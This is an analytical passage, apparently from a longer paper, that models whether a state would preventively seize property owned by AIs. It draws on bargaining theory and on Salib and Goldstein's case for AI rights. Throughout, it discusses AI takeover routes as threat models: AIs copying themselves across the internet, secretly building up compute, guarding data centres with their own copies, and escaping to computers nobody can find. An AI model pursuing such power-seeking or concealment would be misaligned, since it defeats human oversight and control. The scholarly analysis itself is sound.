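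If the AI holders offered the state everything they had, the ruling party could expect 50 per cent (half of 80 per cent plus half of 20 per cent). If it seized, it could expect about 53 per cent, so no offer would be good enough. Bargaining fails because the opposition cannot commit to compensating the ruling party for giving up a popular seizure. Such a seizure is not preventive, since the ruling party would want it even if the AI holders were never going to grow. The same reasoning can protect AI holders. If voters worked for AI-owned companies and would punish a government that broke them up, the ruling party might leave the assets alone even when the state as a whole would gain by taking them.

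## When AI wealth counts as a shift in power

In the ministry's case, the AI holders grew rich while the state's chance of a successful seizure fell, but only the second change matters in the seizure model. If AI holders owned most of the country but the police could still seize all their property in a week, the state would lose nothing by waiting another year. The case for preventive expropriation therefore depends on the factual premise that wealth makes AI holders harder to expropriate.

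AI holders might grow rich without becoming harder to expropriate, or become harder to expropriate for reasons that have little to do with wealth. Salib and Goldstein point out that a fairly capable AI with no rights could gain power by persuading people to help it, by making promises in return for resources, or by copying itself across the internet. If an AI could become as strong by year fifteen in these ways as it would by keeping its power stations, a ministry that seized the stations in year one would gain the stations but still face an equally strong AI. Growing AI wealth therefore gives a state a preventive reason to seize property only to the extent that the seizure would slow the state's loss of power.

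### From money to power

An AI that owns property could spend its earnings on data and computing power (compute) and use them for AI research that makes it more capable. Salib and Goldstein call this the direct route. A more capable AI might find weaknesses in the government's computer security or work out when a raid is coming. With twice as many chips, an AI could also run roughly twice as many copies of itself.

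The indirect routes are the ones human owners use. Weapons would make a raid on a data centre harder, but they are conspicuous, and a government that noticed an AI holder buying them would probably act immediately. Political influence leaves the police as strong as before but affects whether anybody orders them to act. An AI holder that employs a tenth of a city's workers may never need to resist a raid. Salib and Goldstein see a related danger in granting AIs rights too early, because once AIs routinely make contracts, own property and bring lawsuits, people might find it very hard to agree to withdraw those rights. They still think granting rights too early is better than granting them too late. But for an official who already fears AI power, the same difficulty is a reason to act while agreement is still possible.

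A state may also lose power, even if its police remain as strong as ever, by coming to depend on what AI holders sell. This dependence raises the cost of a seizure without lowering its chance of success. The increase matters because a constant cost would make little difference to the state's choice. In the two-period example, seizing at once was worth 1.7. Suppose the chance of success stays at 0.9, but by the second period the data centres run the hospitals and the tax system, so that a seizure would cost 0.7 in disruption. The AI holders then need to offer the state only 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, and waiting is worth at most 1.2, the same as when the chance of success fell to 0.3.

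A state can also depend on AI services that a company owns, but a court can order the company's human directors to keep the service running and imprison them if they refuse. An AI that owns the service has no directors to arrest, so its ownership gives it some power beyond what the state's dependence already creates.

### Why rich people do not pose the same threat

Some people already control fortunes larger than the yearly budgets of small countries, yet few governments plan to seize them for fear of being unable to do so later. This is partly because most great fortunes consist of assets such as shares, bank deposits and land, which belong to whoever the register names, and the state can compel the registrar to change the name. The same is true when the owner is an AI. If most of the 63 per cent in the ministry's case were shares and office buildings, the state could pass a law and transfer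 it as easily in year fifteen as in year one.

A billionaire also has to rely on security guards who have families and legal duties of their own, and most would step aside for a police officer with a warrant. Even if he spent his whole fortune on tutors, he would become only slightly cleverer. An AI that owns property might escape both limits. It could guard its data centres with machines run by copies of itself, which would probably share its goals, and it could spend its money on becoming more capable.

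The comparison with human wealth is therefore reassuring about only some assets. To judge whether power was shifting, a ministry would need to know how much of their wealth AI holders could keep using after the state had cancelled their title to it. Their share of national wealth would be of little help. Chips in a guarded building with its own power supply would count, and digital currency might, but government bonds would not.

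### Low, moderate and high power

Salib and Goldstein accept that rights could make some AIs more dangerous. They argue that whether this would leave people worse off depends on how powerful the AI is to begin with.

| AI's power | Position without rights | What rights change, according to Salib and Goldstein |
|---|---|---|
| Low | People can control it in the long run, and an attack on them would probably fail | Very little, because the extra resources would not make it dangerous |
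| Moderate | People cannot reliably control it, and attacking them is its best choice, but a fight would be costly for it | They give it a reason to keep the peace |
| High | It could defeat people at almost no cost or risk, and it has nothing to gain from trading with them | Nothing, because it has no reason to keep the peace |

On this account, rights raise the risk only if the AI has moderate power when it first receives them, can use them to increase its power meaningfully, and becomes powerful enough to join the high-power group. People would then face a hopeless fight later instead of one they might have won earlier.

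Salib and Goldstein think an AI would have to become extremely powerful to meet the last condition. It would need to be confident of winning with almost no risk and few losses, even if people facing defeat destroyed the resources it wanted. They also argue that rights would at worst delay conflict and cannot make it more likely, because they expect conflict anyway if a moderately powerful AI has no rights.

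These conditions describe when an AI would want to attack, but a state can have reason to seize its property long before that. In the ministry's case, the AI holders would still lose a fight three times in ten in year fifteen. They would be far short of high power, yet that prospect is enough to make the state seize their property at the start. The preventive motive requires only an AI with moderate power that can use its rights to grow stronger. The claim that rights only delay conflict is also weaker than it looks, since it assumes that conflict is practically certain without them. If peace had an even chance without rights, granting rights and provoking a seizure would make things worse.

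The low-power group also presents difficulties. Salib and Goldstein say that an AI that needs only some extra money to become a serious threat is probably not low-power, because it could get the money in other ways. This makes the group safe almost by definition, but it does not help a ministry identify which AIs belong to it. Property might also let an AI become a serious threat in two years instead of twenty, and the speed of a power shift largely determines whether the two sides can manage it by bargaining.

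### Bargaining over things that create power

So far, the AI holders' growth has not depended on the bargain itself. But if wealth is a source of power, any agreement about who owns what also affects who will be stronger later. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, modelled two states dividing territory, where the territory each holds now determines its chance of winning a later war. The model also applies to a state and AI holders dividing national wealth.

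In each period the AI holders propose a division and the state either accepts it or fights. If the state fights, the AI holders win with probability p(x), where x is the share they held in the previous period, and the winner keeps everything from then on. If it accepts, each side enjoys its share for one period and the new shares set the odds for the next. With a discount factor of δ and a cost of fighting of c, the state accepts a new share x′ for the AI holders if

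(1 − p(x))/(1 − δ) − c ≤ (1 − x′) + δ[(1 − p(x′))/(1 − δ) − c].

The left side is the state's expected payoff from fighting now. The right side is the state's share for one more period plus the discounted value of fighting a period later, at the odds produced by the new division. The AI holders ask for the share that makes the two sides equal.

Fearon proves that the two sides never fight in this game, even though the AI holders cannot promise to stop asking for more. The proof assumes that the parties can divide the prize as finely as they like, that neither side is risk-seeking, and that p(x) is continuous, so a small change in wealth changes the odds only slightly. Under these assumptions, the AI holders can always make a demand small enough that the state would rather give in than fight.

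This outcome is peaceful but may still be bad for the state. Suppose that the AI holders' chance of winning equals their share of wealth, that δ is 0.9, and that a fight would cost the state one period's entire national output (c = 1). The AI holders' share then rises by c(1 − δ)², or one percentage point a period. Starting from 5 per cent, they own everything after 95 periods, and the state would not have done better to fight in any of them. In the ministry's case the share grew by almost four points a year, which is too fast for the state in this example to accept, so the AI holders would have to hand back most of each year's gain.

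Fearon found that the result depends heavily on how sensitive the odds are to wealth. He calls high sensitivity "offence dominance" and low sensitivity "defence dominance". If each side has an even chance when wealth is equally divided, his formulas give the following results with the same cost and discount factor.

| Change in the AI holders' odds for each extra point of wealth | Long-run result |
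|---|---|
| 0.5 points | Their share settles at 70 per cent, wherever it starts |
| 1 point | Their share rises by one point a period until they own everything |
| 1.5 points | If they start above 30 per cent, they end up owning everything; if they start below 30 per cent, their share settles at 10 per cent |

The resting point of 70 per cent is high partly because the AI holders make all the offers and the state would lose a great deal by fighting. The high-sensitivity case is the worrying one for a ministry, because whether the AI holders' share of wealth is a few points above or below 30 per cent determines who ends up with nearly everything. A state that expected AI holdings to cross such a line through ordinary growth would want to stop them just before they did.

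Fighting becomes possible if the odds of winning jump, instead of changing smoothly, as one side gains ground. Fearon's example is two countries separated by a river or a mountain range, where a foothold on the far side gives an army a sudden advantage. The problem arises when one side is already strong enough to insist on more than it has, and the smallest concession that would satisfy it would put it across the barrier. An AI holder might be in this position with electricity. If it will accept nothing less than its own generating plant, and the plant would free it from the national grid, then any concession that satisfies it also ends its dependence on the grid.

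### When the parties can bargain over power itself

*Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) builds a formal model around Fearon's remark that a rising party can avoid an attack by giving up some of its strength. Two sides divide a territory, which they value for its own sake, and military resources, which matter only because they affect who would win a war. War never occurs in this model, however large or fast the expected shift in power, because a rising party that hands over weapons today cannot demand as much tomorrow.

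The result applies well to battleships, because scrapping one reduces its owner's power without reducing its income. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States scrapped warships, some of them unfinished, to calm a naval rivalry, and Chadefaux treats this as a bargain over power. Giving up armed drones would likewise reduce an AI holder's power without reducing its income.

Chadefaux finds that bargaining can fail when the same asset provides both benefit and power, as territory or money does, and the two sides value the future differently. Suppose there are two periods, a seizure in the first has a 0.5 chance of success, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. If the state gets 60 per cent of the wealth in the first period, its chance of success in the second falls to 0.1, and if it gets 70 per cent, its chance falls only to 0.2. The state makes the offers, so in the second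 period it can claim a share equal to its chance of success plus the 0.1 that the AI holders would lose by fighting.

If both sides care equally about the two periods, the state can take 70 per cent now and 30 per cent later. Each side then gets 1.0 in total, and the state expects only 0.9 from fighting. If the AI holders care only about the present, they refuse to let the state take more than 60 per cent now, because they can expect 0.4 from fighting. The state would then get 0.6 now and 0.2 later, a total of 0.8. That is less than the 0.9 it expects from fighting, so it seizes the property.

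The dangerous combination is thus an impatient rising party and a patient declining one. It is hard to say whether AI holders would be impatient. An AI that expected a newer model to replace it within a year might care little about what happened after that, but one with secure property and no natural lifespan might be far more patient than a government facing an election. Chadefaux warns that nobody can readily observe how much states discount the future, and the same is surely true of AIs.

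Another obstacle Chadefaux identifies is that a party that weakens itself to reassure one rival also becomes weaker against everybody else. An AI holder that gave up half its compute to satisfy the finance ministry might then lose its business to other AI holders, or be unable to defend itself against foreign hackers. Some strengths, such as knowledge and training, also cannot be transferred at all. Chadefaux thinks this matters less than it seems, because such strengths usually need a material base. This is true of an AI's skill, which it cannot use without chips to run on.

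### Property in compute

Compute is the hardest case for an AI property right, because it is the asset an AI is likely to want most and the one that adds most to its power. An AI uses the same chips to work, do research and resist seizure. If the law lets AIs own compute, they can earn money with it, buy more, and become more capable, and each step lowers the state's chance of taking it back. Granting the right therefore causes the shift in power that gives the state a reason to revoke it.

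The two-period example illustrates how little room this may leave. Suppose that an AI holder that spent its whole first-period income on compute would cut the state's chance of a successful seizure from 0.9 to 0.3, and that smaller purchases would have proportionate effects. Buying compute leaves the holder less money to pay the state now and reduces what the state can claim later. Even if the holder gives the state the rest of its income, the state prefers to seize once more than a sixteenth of that income goes into compute.

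Goldstein describes two other disputes with the same structure, over whether AIs may improve themselves and whether people may keep a reliable way to shut an AI down. He argues that it is not obvious that any compromise on self-improvement is possible, because letting AIs improve even a little would allow a small shift in power.

Fearon's result suggests that Goldstein's view is too pessimistic as a general rule. Two parties can bargain over small shifts in power, provided that the odds change smoothly and the weaker party receives something in return for each step. Goldstein's case is stronger where progress comes in jumps, as he expects of some AI abilities. If a small purchase of compute might bring a large and unpredictable gain in ability, the state cannot judge how much power it would concede by allowing the purchase.

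Salib and Goldstein note that an off-switch that works only some of the time would still make attacking people riskier for an AI. The parties could therefore bargain over how reliable the switch is, not just whether to have one. Power stations, office buildings and cash fall between government bonds and chips, so a state might have lasting reason to respect one kind of AI property and not another.

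### How fast AI is growing

There are no figures for the growth of AI-held wealth, because AIs cannot own anything. The available figures measure AI capability and the revenue of companies that sell AI.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) put the doubling time nearer four months. METR's figure for GPT-4, released in March 2023, was about three and a half minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gave at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude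 Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer.

Revenue has grown quickly too. OpenAI's annualised revenue was over 20 billion dollars in 2025, according to its chief financial officer (Sherwood News, 2026, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*). By September 2026 it was reportedly nearing 70 billion dollars, though this figure is less certain because it comes from unnamed sources (Axios, September 2026, *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*). A single unnamed source put Anthropic's at over 65 billion dollars at the end of July (Reuters, August 2026, *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*). At these rates, the two companies together would take in about 135 billion dollars a year. That is more than many national governments spend, but about a fiftieth of the roughly 7 trillion dollars that the United States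 federal government spends.

Company revenue belongs to companies with human shareholders, so it is not AI-held property, and the companies spend most of it on chips, electricity and salaries. But it is a rough guide to what AIs might earn if the law let them keep the money, because it shows that customers will pay a great deal for work that AIs do.

A more capable AI is also not necessarily more likely to defeat an attempt to seize its property. A model that can finish a two-day programming task may be no better than its predecessor at stopping an engineer from switching off the electricity. If AIs remained in buildings that the police could enter, the METR trend could continue for years without lowering the state's chance of a successful seizure. That chance could also fall abruptly if one new ability let an AI move itself to computers that nobody could find.

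### What the state cannot observe

Besides the weakness of test scores, Goldstein gives several reasons why AI capability is hard to translate into odds. An AI's plans for solving a problem emerge from training and are not written by its designers, so even its makers have limited insight into how it would act. Its behaviour in tests may not carry over to new surroundings. AIs also have an unusual mix of strengths and weaknesses compared with people, and some familiar weapons, such as poison gas, would not affect them. A fight might be over access to information instead of territory, and many decisions in it might take less than a second.

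He also expects people to be overconfident, because many will assume that AIs can never be more than obedient tools and will rate their own chance of winning at 100 per cent. In the seizure model, an official who is sure that the state will always win sees no power shift, and so has no preventive reason to seize anything. She is also unlikely to offer the AI holders much. If the AIs know their chances are better than she thinks, they may refuse terms she considers generous, so her misjudgment could still lead to war.

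A government that cannot measure power directly will look for a substitute it can count. Goldstein quotes the political scientist Jack Levy, who observed that leaders of declining states treat the speed of a shift in power as a sign of how far it will go. AI wealth would be a tempting substitute because registers record it and its growth is easy to graph. A ministry that relied on it might seize the property of an AI that had put all its money into office buildings and overlook one that was poorer but more powerful because it had spent everything on research.

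In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) consider a rising party that chooses whether to turn its resources into strength. They argue that most large, rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investment, whereas other scholars had treated shifts from economic growth as enough to cause preventive war. If a rival can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the investment and peace prevails. If the investment may go undetected, a state may be tempted to complete it in secret. Its rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence of any investment.

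Adding such a choice to the two-period seizure example illustrates the logic. Suppose the state's chance of success stays at 0.9 unless the AI holders secretly spend 0.2 on strengthening themselves, in which case it falls to 0.3. They give the state all their first-period income in either case. If the state leaves them alone, they keep 0.2 in the second period without the build-up. With it, they keep 0.8, or 0.6 after subtracting its cost. If the state seizes at once, they can expect 0.2, minus anything they have spent.

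With full visibility, the state would see any building and seize, so the AI holders do not build and the state has no reason to act. With no visibility, the holders would build if the state never seized. If it always seized, they would have no reason to build, and the state would be attacking harmless owners for nothing. The only equilibrium is for both sides to act unpredictably. The holders build one time in six, which makes the state indifferent between seizing and waiting, and the state seizes two times in three, which makes the holders indifferent about building. Five out of six seizures therefore fall on owners that have built nothing.

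Imperfect visibility can be enough to prevent this. If the state had a two-in-three chance of discovering a secret build-up in time, the AI holders would expect no gain from building even if the state seized only when it had evidence, so it could safely wait for evidence. If the build-up cost less, the state would need a better chance of detecting it.

Compute makes detection difficult because a data centre answering customers' questions looks much the same from outside as one training a stronger model. An AI holder's purchases might be public while their use remained hidden, and in Debs and Monteiro's account hidden use is what provokes an attack based on suspicion alone. Even an AI holder whose wealth and chip purchases grew openly, and for innocent purposes, could look just like one preparing for a fight.

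A state that is unsure of an AI's goals has options between leaving the AI's assets alone and taking them. *Hedging for Better Bets*, in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, models a declining state that does not know whether its rival's goals conflict with its own. The state can respond with limited containment, which gives a hostile rival less reason to pretend to be friendly. If the rival cooperates anyway, the state has better evidence of its good intentions. In the model, this evidence is enough to dissuade the state from preventive war even when the power shift is large, and preventive war is rational only when the state knows that the rival's goals are incompatible with its own.

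A ministry could apply the same idea by limiting how many chips AI holders may buy each year and watching how they respond. But the article's reassuring result depends on a real chance that the two sides want compatible things, and Salib and Goldstein's proposal is designed for AIs whose goals conflict with people's from the start. If a ministry believed this of the AI holders, it could learn little from their good behaviour under restriction about how they would act once they were strong enough to ignore the limits.

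## Whether gains from trade make seizure too costly

A government that seizes AI property also loses a trading partner. Salib and Goldstein expect this loss to deter seizure, which is their answer to the Thucydides Trap, the pressure on a declining party to strike while it is still ahead. If the AI holders' vaccines and software are worth more to people than the data centres would be in the state's hands, the government has no reason to seize the data centres, even if the holders will be much stronger in fifteen years.

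### Why trade might succeed where protection fails

A law that only protects AIs from deletion or reprogramming leaves little room for agreement. In Salib and Goldstein's example, where a one-sided attack is worth 5,000, people can keep the peace by giving an obedient AI anything between 1,000 and 2,000. If the attack is worth 4,500, the upper limit drops to 1,500, and at 3,999 no division keeps the peace.

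Even when the arrangement works, people are safe only while they exploit the AI. If they became kinder and let it pursue its own goals, its best option would be to attack them. Every improvement in its treatment also leaves people worse off, which gives the AI reason to doubt that the improvement will last.

Trade differs because both sides gain from every exchange. Salib and Goldstein add it to their game by letting the two sides choose, round after round, between attacking and making a small contract that a court will enforce. A completed contract is worth 3 to each side and leaves both free to trade again. An attack ends the game. They reduce the choices to these:

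| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | AIs 1,000; humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000; humans 0 |
| **AIs trade** | AIs 0; humans 5,000 | AIs more than 5,000; humans more than 5,000 |

After 1,667 rounds, each side has earned 5,001 from trade, which is more than it could have got by attacking. Attacking is still the best reply to an attack, so war remains possible, but a side that expects the other to trade no longer prefers to attack. In *44*, an episode of Filan's podcast on AI risk (Filan 2025), Salib explains how contracts would help. He says the two sides can play the trading game repeatedly but can go to war only once, because afterwards there is nobody left to play with.

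Some evidence suggests that trade discourages violence between people. Salib and Goldstein cite a 1999 review that found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as to conflict. They also cite research finding less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trade, and a randomised trial in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These results make it plausible that trade lowers the risk of conflict in general, but the ministry needs to know whether trade restrains a party that expects to become much weaker.

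### How much trade has to pay

One objection is that a legislature can repeal a right to own property as easily as a right not to be deleted, and would be more tempted to confiscate property if the AIs that own it became enormously rich. Salib and Goldstein would reply that people will keep the property right because they benefit from keeping it, so the objection depends on whether they do.

Salib and Goldstein's game leaves out discounting, and they are not quite right that adding it would in general only mean that more rounds were needed. If each round is worth a fraction δ of the one before, an endless series of payoffs of 3 is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total, which exceeds the 5,000 from attacking only if δ is above 0.9994. With a lower δ, no number of rounds is enough. A state that values next year at 90 per cent of this year would need at least 176 rounds a year, worth about 528. Salib and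 Goldstein imagine billions of contracts, so the number of rounds is not a problem, but at that discount rate trade has to bring the state, every year, a little over a tenth of what it could get by attacking.

In the game, 5,000 is also the attacker's total for the whole game, including everything it earned before it attacked. A real state keeps what it has already gained from trade, such as hospitals built with the proceeds. After 2,000 rounds, a state that had earned 6,000 would weigh the 5,000 it could seize against what it expected from future trade, not against the 6,000. A long history of profitable trade therefore doesn't protect AI holders unless the state expects more of it.

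The amount available to seize also grows from its initial 5,000. In the ministry's case, AI-held wealth doubles every three years, so after fifteen years it is thirty-two times as large.

The game's biggest omission is that neither side ever grows stronger. The payoffs in round 1,667 are the same as in round 1, so the game cannot show whether trade escapes the Thucydides Trap. Salib and Goldstein argue that it does because the trap is a zero-sum problem and trade is positive-sum. But in the model of a state facing AI holders that grow stronger, seizure was already wasteful, and both sides always preferred some bargain to it. The state seized because it could not count on getting its share once it was weak. Trade makes the total larger, which helps only if some of the extra still reaches people when they can no longer demand it. Writing alone about war between AIs and people, Goldstein lists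 power shifts among the reasons the two would struggle to strike credible bargains.

### Adding trade to the seizure model

We can add Salib and Goldstein's reply to the seizure model with two quantities. Let k be the share of output that survives a seizure. If the AI holders' willing work accounts for 40 per cent of what their assets produce, and nobody can replace it, k is 0.6. Let v be the part of each period's output that reaches people through trade, as wages, profits or useful goods, however weak the state has become. Output is 1 per period, including v, and any attempt at seizure, successful or not, ends trade permanently.

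The first case varies only k, the share of output that survives a seizure. As before, the state's chance of a successful seizure falls from 0.9 to 0.3, and an attempt costs 0.1. Over two periods, seizing at once is worth 1.8k − 0.1. Waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.3k − 0.1, because the AI holders can hand over the whole first-period output and will later offer only what the state could get by force. The state seizes if k is greater than two-thirds, so a seizure that destroyed more than a third of the output would not be worth attempting.

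If the periods continue forever and the discount factor is 0.9, the protection nearly disappears. Seizing is worth 9k − 0.1, and waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9(3k − 0.1), so the state seizes if k is greater than about 0.16. A seizure therefore has to destroy about 84 per cent of the output in every later period before the state would rather wait. The threshold is this high because a destructive seizure brings the state less today but also weakens its later threats, so the AI holders will pay it less in future.

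Trade income has no such side effect. If people keep earning v every period, waiting is worth 1 + 9v, and the state waits if v is at least k − 0.12.

| Share of output that survives seizure (k) | Value of seizing now | Value of waiting without trade income | Trade income (v) that prevents seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.9 | 3.61 | 0.88 |
| 0.75 | 6.65 | 2.94 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 4.4 | 2.26 | 0.38 |
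| 0.25 | 2.15 | 1.59 | 0.13 |

These are large shares. If half the output survived a seizure, people would have to receive 38 per cent of everything the AI-held assets produced. If they did, the state would have no reason to seize the assets even if its chance of winning later fell to zero, because the condition no longer depends on that chance. Apart from the AI holders giving up their growing strength, lasting trade income is the only thing in the model so far that makes the future balance of power irrelevant.

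Growth makes the required share smaller. In Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, condensed from a longer article, Salib and Goldstein argue that free AI workers would cause faster growth than owned ones, and that this growth would eventually outweigh what the AIs consumed. If AIs consumed half of everything, people would still be better off once the economy was more than twice the size it would otherwise have reached. Suppose output grows by 5 per cent a period while trade continues and stops growing after a seizure. The required share then falls from 0.88 to 0.46 if all output survives the seizure, and from 0.38 to 0.20 if half does.

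Growth that goes entirely to the AI holders has almost no such effect, because a finance ministry has little reason to protect a boom that will give its citizens nothing. With no trade income, the same 5 per cent moves the threshold for k only from 0.160 to 0.164.

### What a state could take and still use

The value of k depends on what the AI holders own. Government bonds and bank deposits keep nearly all their value when ownership changes. Office buildings and power stations keep working if the state can find people to run them. Shares in a company whose profits come from the work of its AI owner could quickly lose most of their value. Chips are useful only to someone with a good AI to run on them, and the owner might destroy them before the state can seize them. Salib and Goldstein point out that a party facing defeat can destroy its own resources to keep them from the enemy, as retreating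 armies burn crops.

A state cannot seize work that nobody has done yet. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) considers a very strong AI facing weak humans. He argues that a patient predator does better to take part of what its victims produce each year than to take everything once, because people who expect to lose everything will produce very little. In the ministry's case the roles are reversed, since the state is the stronger party for now and the work at stake is the AI holders'. The same reasoning would lead a patient state to tax them moderately instead of seizing their property.

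The argument that a state gains more by taxing AI holders than by seizing their property assumes that the state will remain strong enough to tax them. A state that expects to lose that power within fifteen years cannot count on tax revenue after that, however patient it is, so it has more reason to seize the property while it can. AI holders can protect their future earnings by threatening to stop working, but the threat does little to protect data centres they have already bought. An AI that saved and invested, as Salib and Goldstein's proposal encourages, would therefore have more to lose than one that lived from contract to contract and owned little worth seizing.

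The state might instead force the AIs to go on working. Salib and Goldstein think this would go badly, because an AI that cannot keep its earnings has no reason to work hard or invent anything. It also would not see the prices that show which work is most valuable. They add that punishing and watching AIs is harder and more expensive than doing the same to people. They cite a study that found that abolishing serfdom in Russia raised national output by nearly 18 per cent, and industrial output by between 39 and 86 per cent. Another found that energy workers in East Germany were less than half as productive as those in West Germany.

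These figures give rough values of k. If freeing the serfs raised output by 18 per cent, the unfree economy produced about 85 per cent of what the free one could. For industry alone the figure is between 54 and 72 per cent, and for East German energy workers it is below 50. Nobody knows whether AIs would resemble serfs, but losses of this size would not deter a state in the endless model, where k has to fall to 0.16 before seizure stops being worthwhile. The Windfall Trust post also concedes that unfree labour was often immensely profitable for those who controlled it, while making everybody else poorer. A government that seized AI property to benefit a few supporters would care more about their profits than about the country's loss.

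The state may not need compulsion, because it could run a more obedient AI on the captured chips. If a company can replace a disobedient AI with a better-behaved one, so can a state that has taken over the data centre.

Even a poor replacement for the AI holders could make seizure worthwhile. Suppose their assets would yield only 10 per cent of their former output without any AI to run them. Then k would be 0.10, below the 0.16 threshold, and the state would leave the assets alone. A replacement that could do just a fourteenth of the lost work would raise k above 0.16 and make seizure worthwhile. If the replacement could do 60 per cent of the lost work, k would be 0.64, and people would need to receive over half of the output through trade before the state would prefer to wait.

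Two points favour the AI holders. First, the state would have to trust the new AI. Salib and Goldstein regard misalignment, the tendency of AIs to pursue goals that people do not want, as an unsolved problem. A state that expelled one misaligned AI and installed another would have fought for nothing, and the second AI would know what had happened to the first. Second, the AI holders might be far more capable than any AI the state could obtain, in which case the replacement would run their data centres badly. Both points weaken if researchers get better at making AIs obedient. This progress would make people safer in most ways, but it would also make any remaining disobedient AIs easier to replace, and so their property less secure.

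The state might also hope to resume trading with other AIs after the seizure. Those AIs could still deal with people they trusted, without relying on the courts. When Filan asked whether reputation could replace contract law, Salib agreed that it matters a good deal in the ordinary economy, but said that systems relying on it alone tend to be small and close-knit, with the same people dealing with each other repeatedly. A state that had just confiscated the property of its largest AI trading partners would have a poor reputation with the rest. Still, some trade might survive, and any that did would make seizure more attractive than the model suggests.

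Another reason Salib and Goldstein give for optimism is that governments enforce the contracts of foreign companies and immigrants who cannot vote, and few tax them so heavily that their rights become worthless. They think governments hold back because such taxes would destroy the benefits of trading with these groups. That is a good reason to expect restraint from a government tempted to seize property for revenue, but it is weaker evidence about one that wants to stop AIs from becoming too powerful, because hardly any foreign company threatens to become stronger than the country it operates in.

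### Whether people will have anything to sell

The value of k depends on how easily the state can replace the AI holders, and v depends on how easily the AI holders can replace people. Salib and Goldstein accept that if people had nothing to offer, AIs would again do best to seize human resources at once. But they think it could take much longer than most expect before that happens. As an example of the more common view, they quote Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, who wrote that AI may affect about 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies, and that in roughly half of these it may take over key tasks and reduce wages and hiring.

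People may keep an absolute advantage in some tasks for a while, meaning they can do them at lower cost than AIs can. Robots are still clumsy at delicate work, and AIs might even come to prefer that humans do certain things. Salib and Goldstein do not expect this advantage to last forever, and their main argument concerns comparative advantage. A person has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less to do it than someone else would.

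Their example is a tax lawyer, Alice, who bills clients 1,000 dollars an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would need an hour and charges 300 dollars. Alice is faster, but doing her own return would cost her 500 dollars in lost fees, so she hires Betty. Similarly, an AI that cares only about finding prime numbers might be better than any person at repairing its servers, but it would still hire a person if the repair would take up computing power it could use to find primes.

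The argument works only if AIs are short of something that people do not need. An AI can copy itself, so unlike Alice, it does not run out of time. If it is short of chips, it can hire people and pay them in vaccine formulas or electricity, which it can spare. If it is short of electricity, it will not hire them, because people need energy to live and the AI could use that energy better. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. They suggest that a very capable AI would end the shortage by inventing fusion reactors, but this would prevent seizure only if the AI preferred waiting for the reactors to taking the power stations.

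They also argue that human work becomes more valuable to AIs as AIs become more capable, because an AI then gives up more valuable work whenever it does anything else. This need not follow if the AI improves equally at the tasks it could hire people to do. Suppose a repair takes an AI two chip-hours, and a chip-hour spent on its main work is worth 20 dollars. The AI will pay a person up to 40 dollars for the repair. If it becomes ten times better at its main work and no better at repairs, it will pay up to 400 dollars. If it becomes ten times better at both, the repair takes 0.2 chip-hours worth 200 dollars each, and it will still pay at most 40 dollars.

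In the last case the repairer's wage has not fallen, but the AI produces ten times as much as before, so the repairer's share of the output has fallen by nine-tenths. The ministry has to worry about the share because the prize has grown with the output. People would keep their share in this example only if AIs made no progress on the tasks that people do. A glut of chips would also hurt people, because each chip-hour would be worth less and there would be less reason to save it by hiring them.

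When a commenter on a web forum asked whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything, Salib and Goldstein mentioned the Baumol effect, or cost disease, along with absolute and comparative advantage. The Baumol effect could raise the human share instead. When one part of the economy becomes very productive, its prices fall, and people spend more of their income on whatever has not become cheaper. During the twentieth century, farming and manufacturing became far more efficient and their share of the economy shrank. If AIs made most goods almost free, slow human work such as nursing might come to account for most spending.

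Whether the human share would grow depends on what buyers want and how readily they accept substitutes. It could grow if patients insisted on human nurses, but not if a robot would do just as well. An AI that wants only prime numbers will not spend its money on nursing, however cheap everything else becomes. Salib and Goldstein do not claim to know the answer, and they worry that human advantages might disappear within years instead of decades, faster than people can retrain. Without a firmer answer, the ministry can hardly count on 38 per cent.

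People could receive income from AI holders besides wages. Salib and Goldstein suggest that companies could get a share of the earnings of the AIs they create, and that governments could tax large fortunes, whether people or AIs own them, and redistribute the money. Neither would count towards v, because both depend on enforcement. The state would have to be able to collect the tax, and a company owed a share of an AI's earnings would need a court that the AI could not ignore. Wages are different, because an AI that wants repairs next month has to keep the repairer willing and able to do them.

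### Whether strong AIs would keep buying

A strong AI could take by force what it now pays for, but Thompson gives reasons to think it would hold back, in the setting the paper was written for. If several strong AIs competed for human output, people could move to whichever treated them best, and an AI that took too much would lose its workers. If there were only one AI and people could not flee it, a patient AI would take part of what they made and leave them enough to go on producing. If it had no long-term stake in them, they could refuse to produce more than they needed to survive unless it paid in advance. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires a short-sighted AI and people who can neither punish it nor escape.

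Thompson's argument supports part of what Salib and Goldstein need, because it gives a strong AI a reason not to destroy people whose work it wants. But people are worse off at each step of the argument, and a ruler who leaves them enough to keep working need not leave them a third or a half of the output. The argument also assumes that human output is worth having, which is the point in dispute. An official who accepted the whole argument might still seize the data centres, since the future it describes is better than extinction but much worse than the present.

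Her decision depends on the trade she expects, which may differ a good deal from the trade she sees now. The political scientist Dale Copeland made this distinction central to his trade expectations theory in the 1990s. He argued that a state that depends heavily on trade tends to keep the peace if it expects the trade to continue, and becomes more likely to fight if it expects to lose it. On this view, liberals could be right that trade prevents war because war would interrupt it, and realists could be right that trade makes states dependent on each other and therefore afraid of being cut off.

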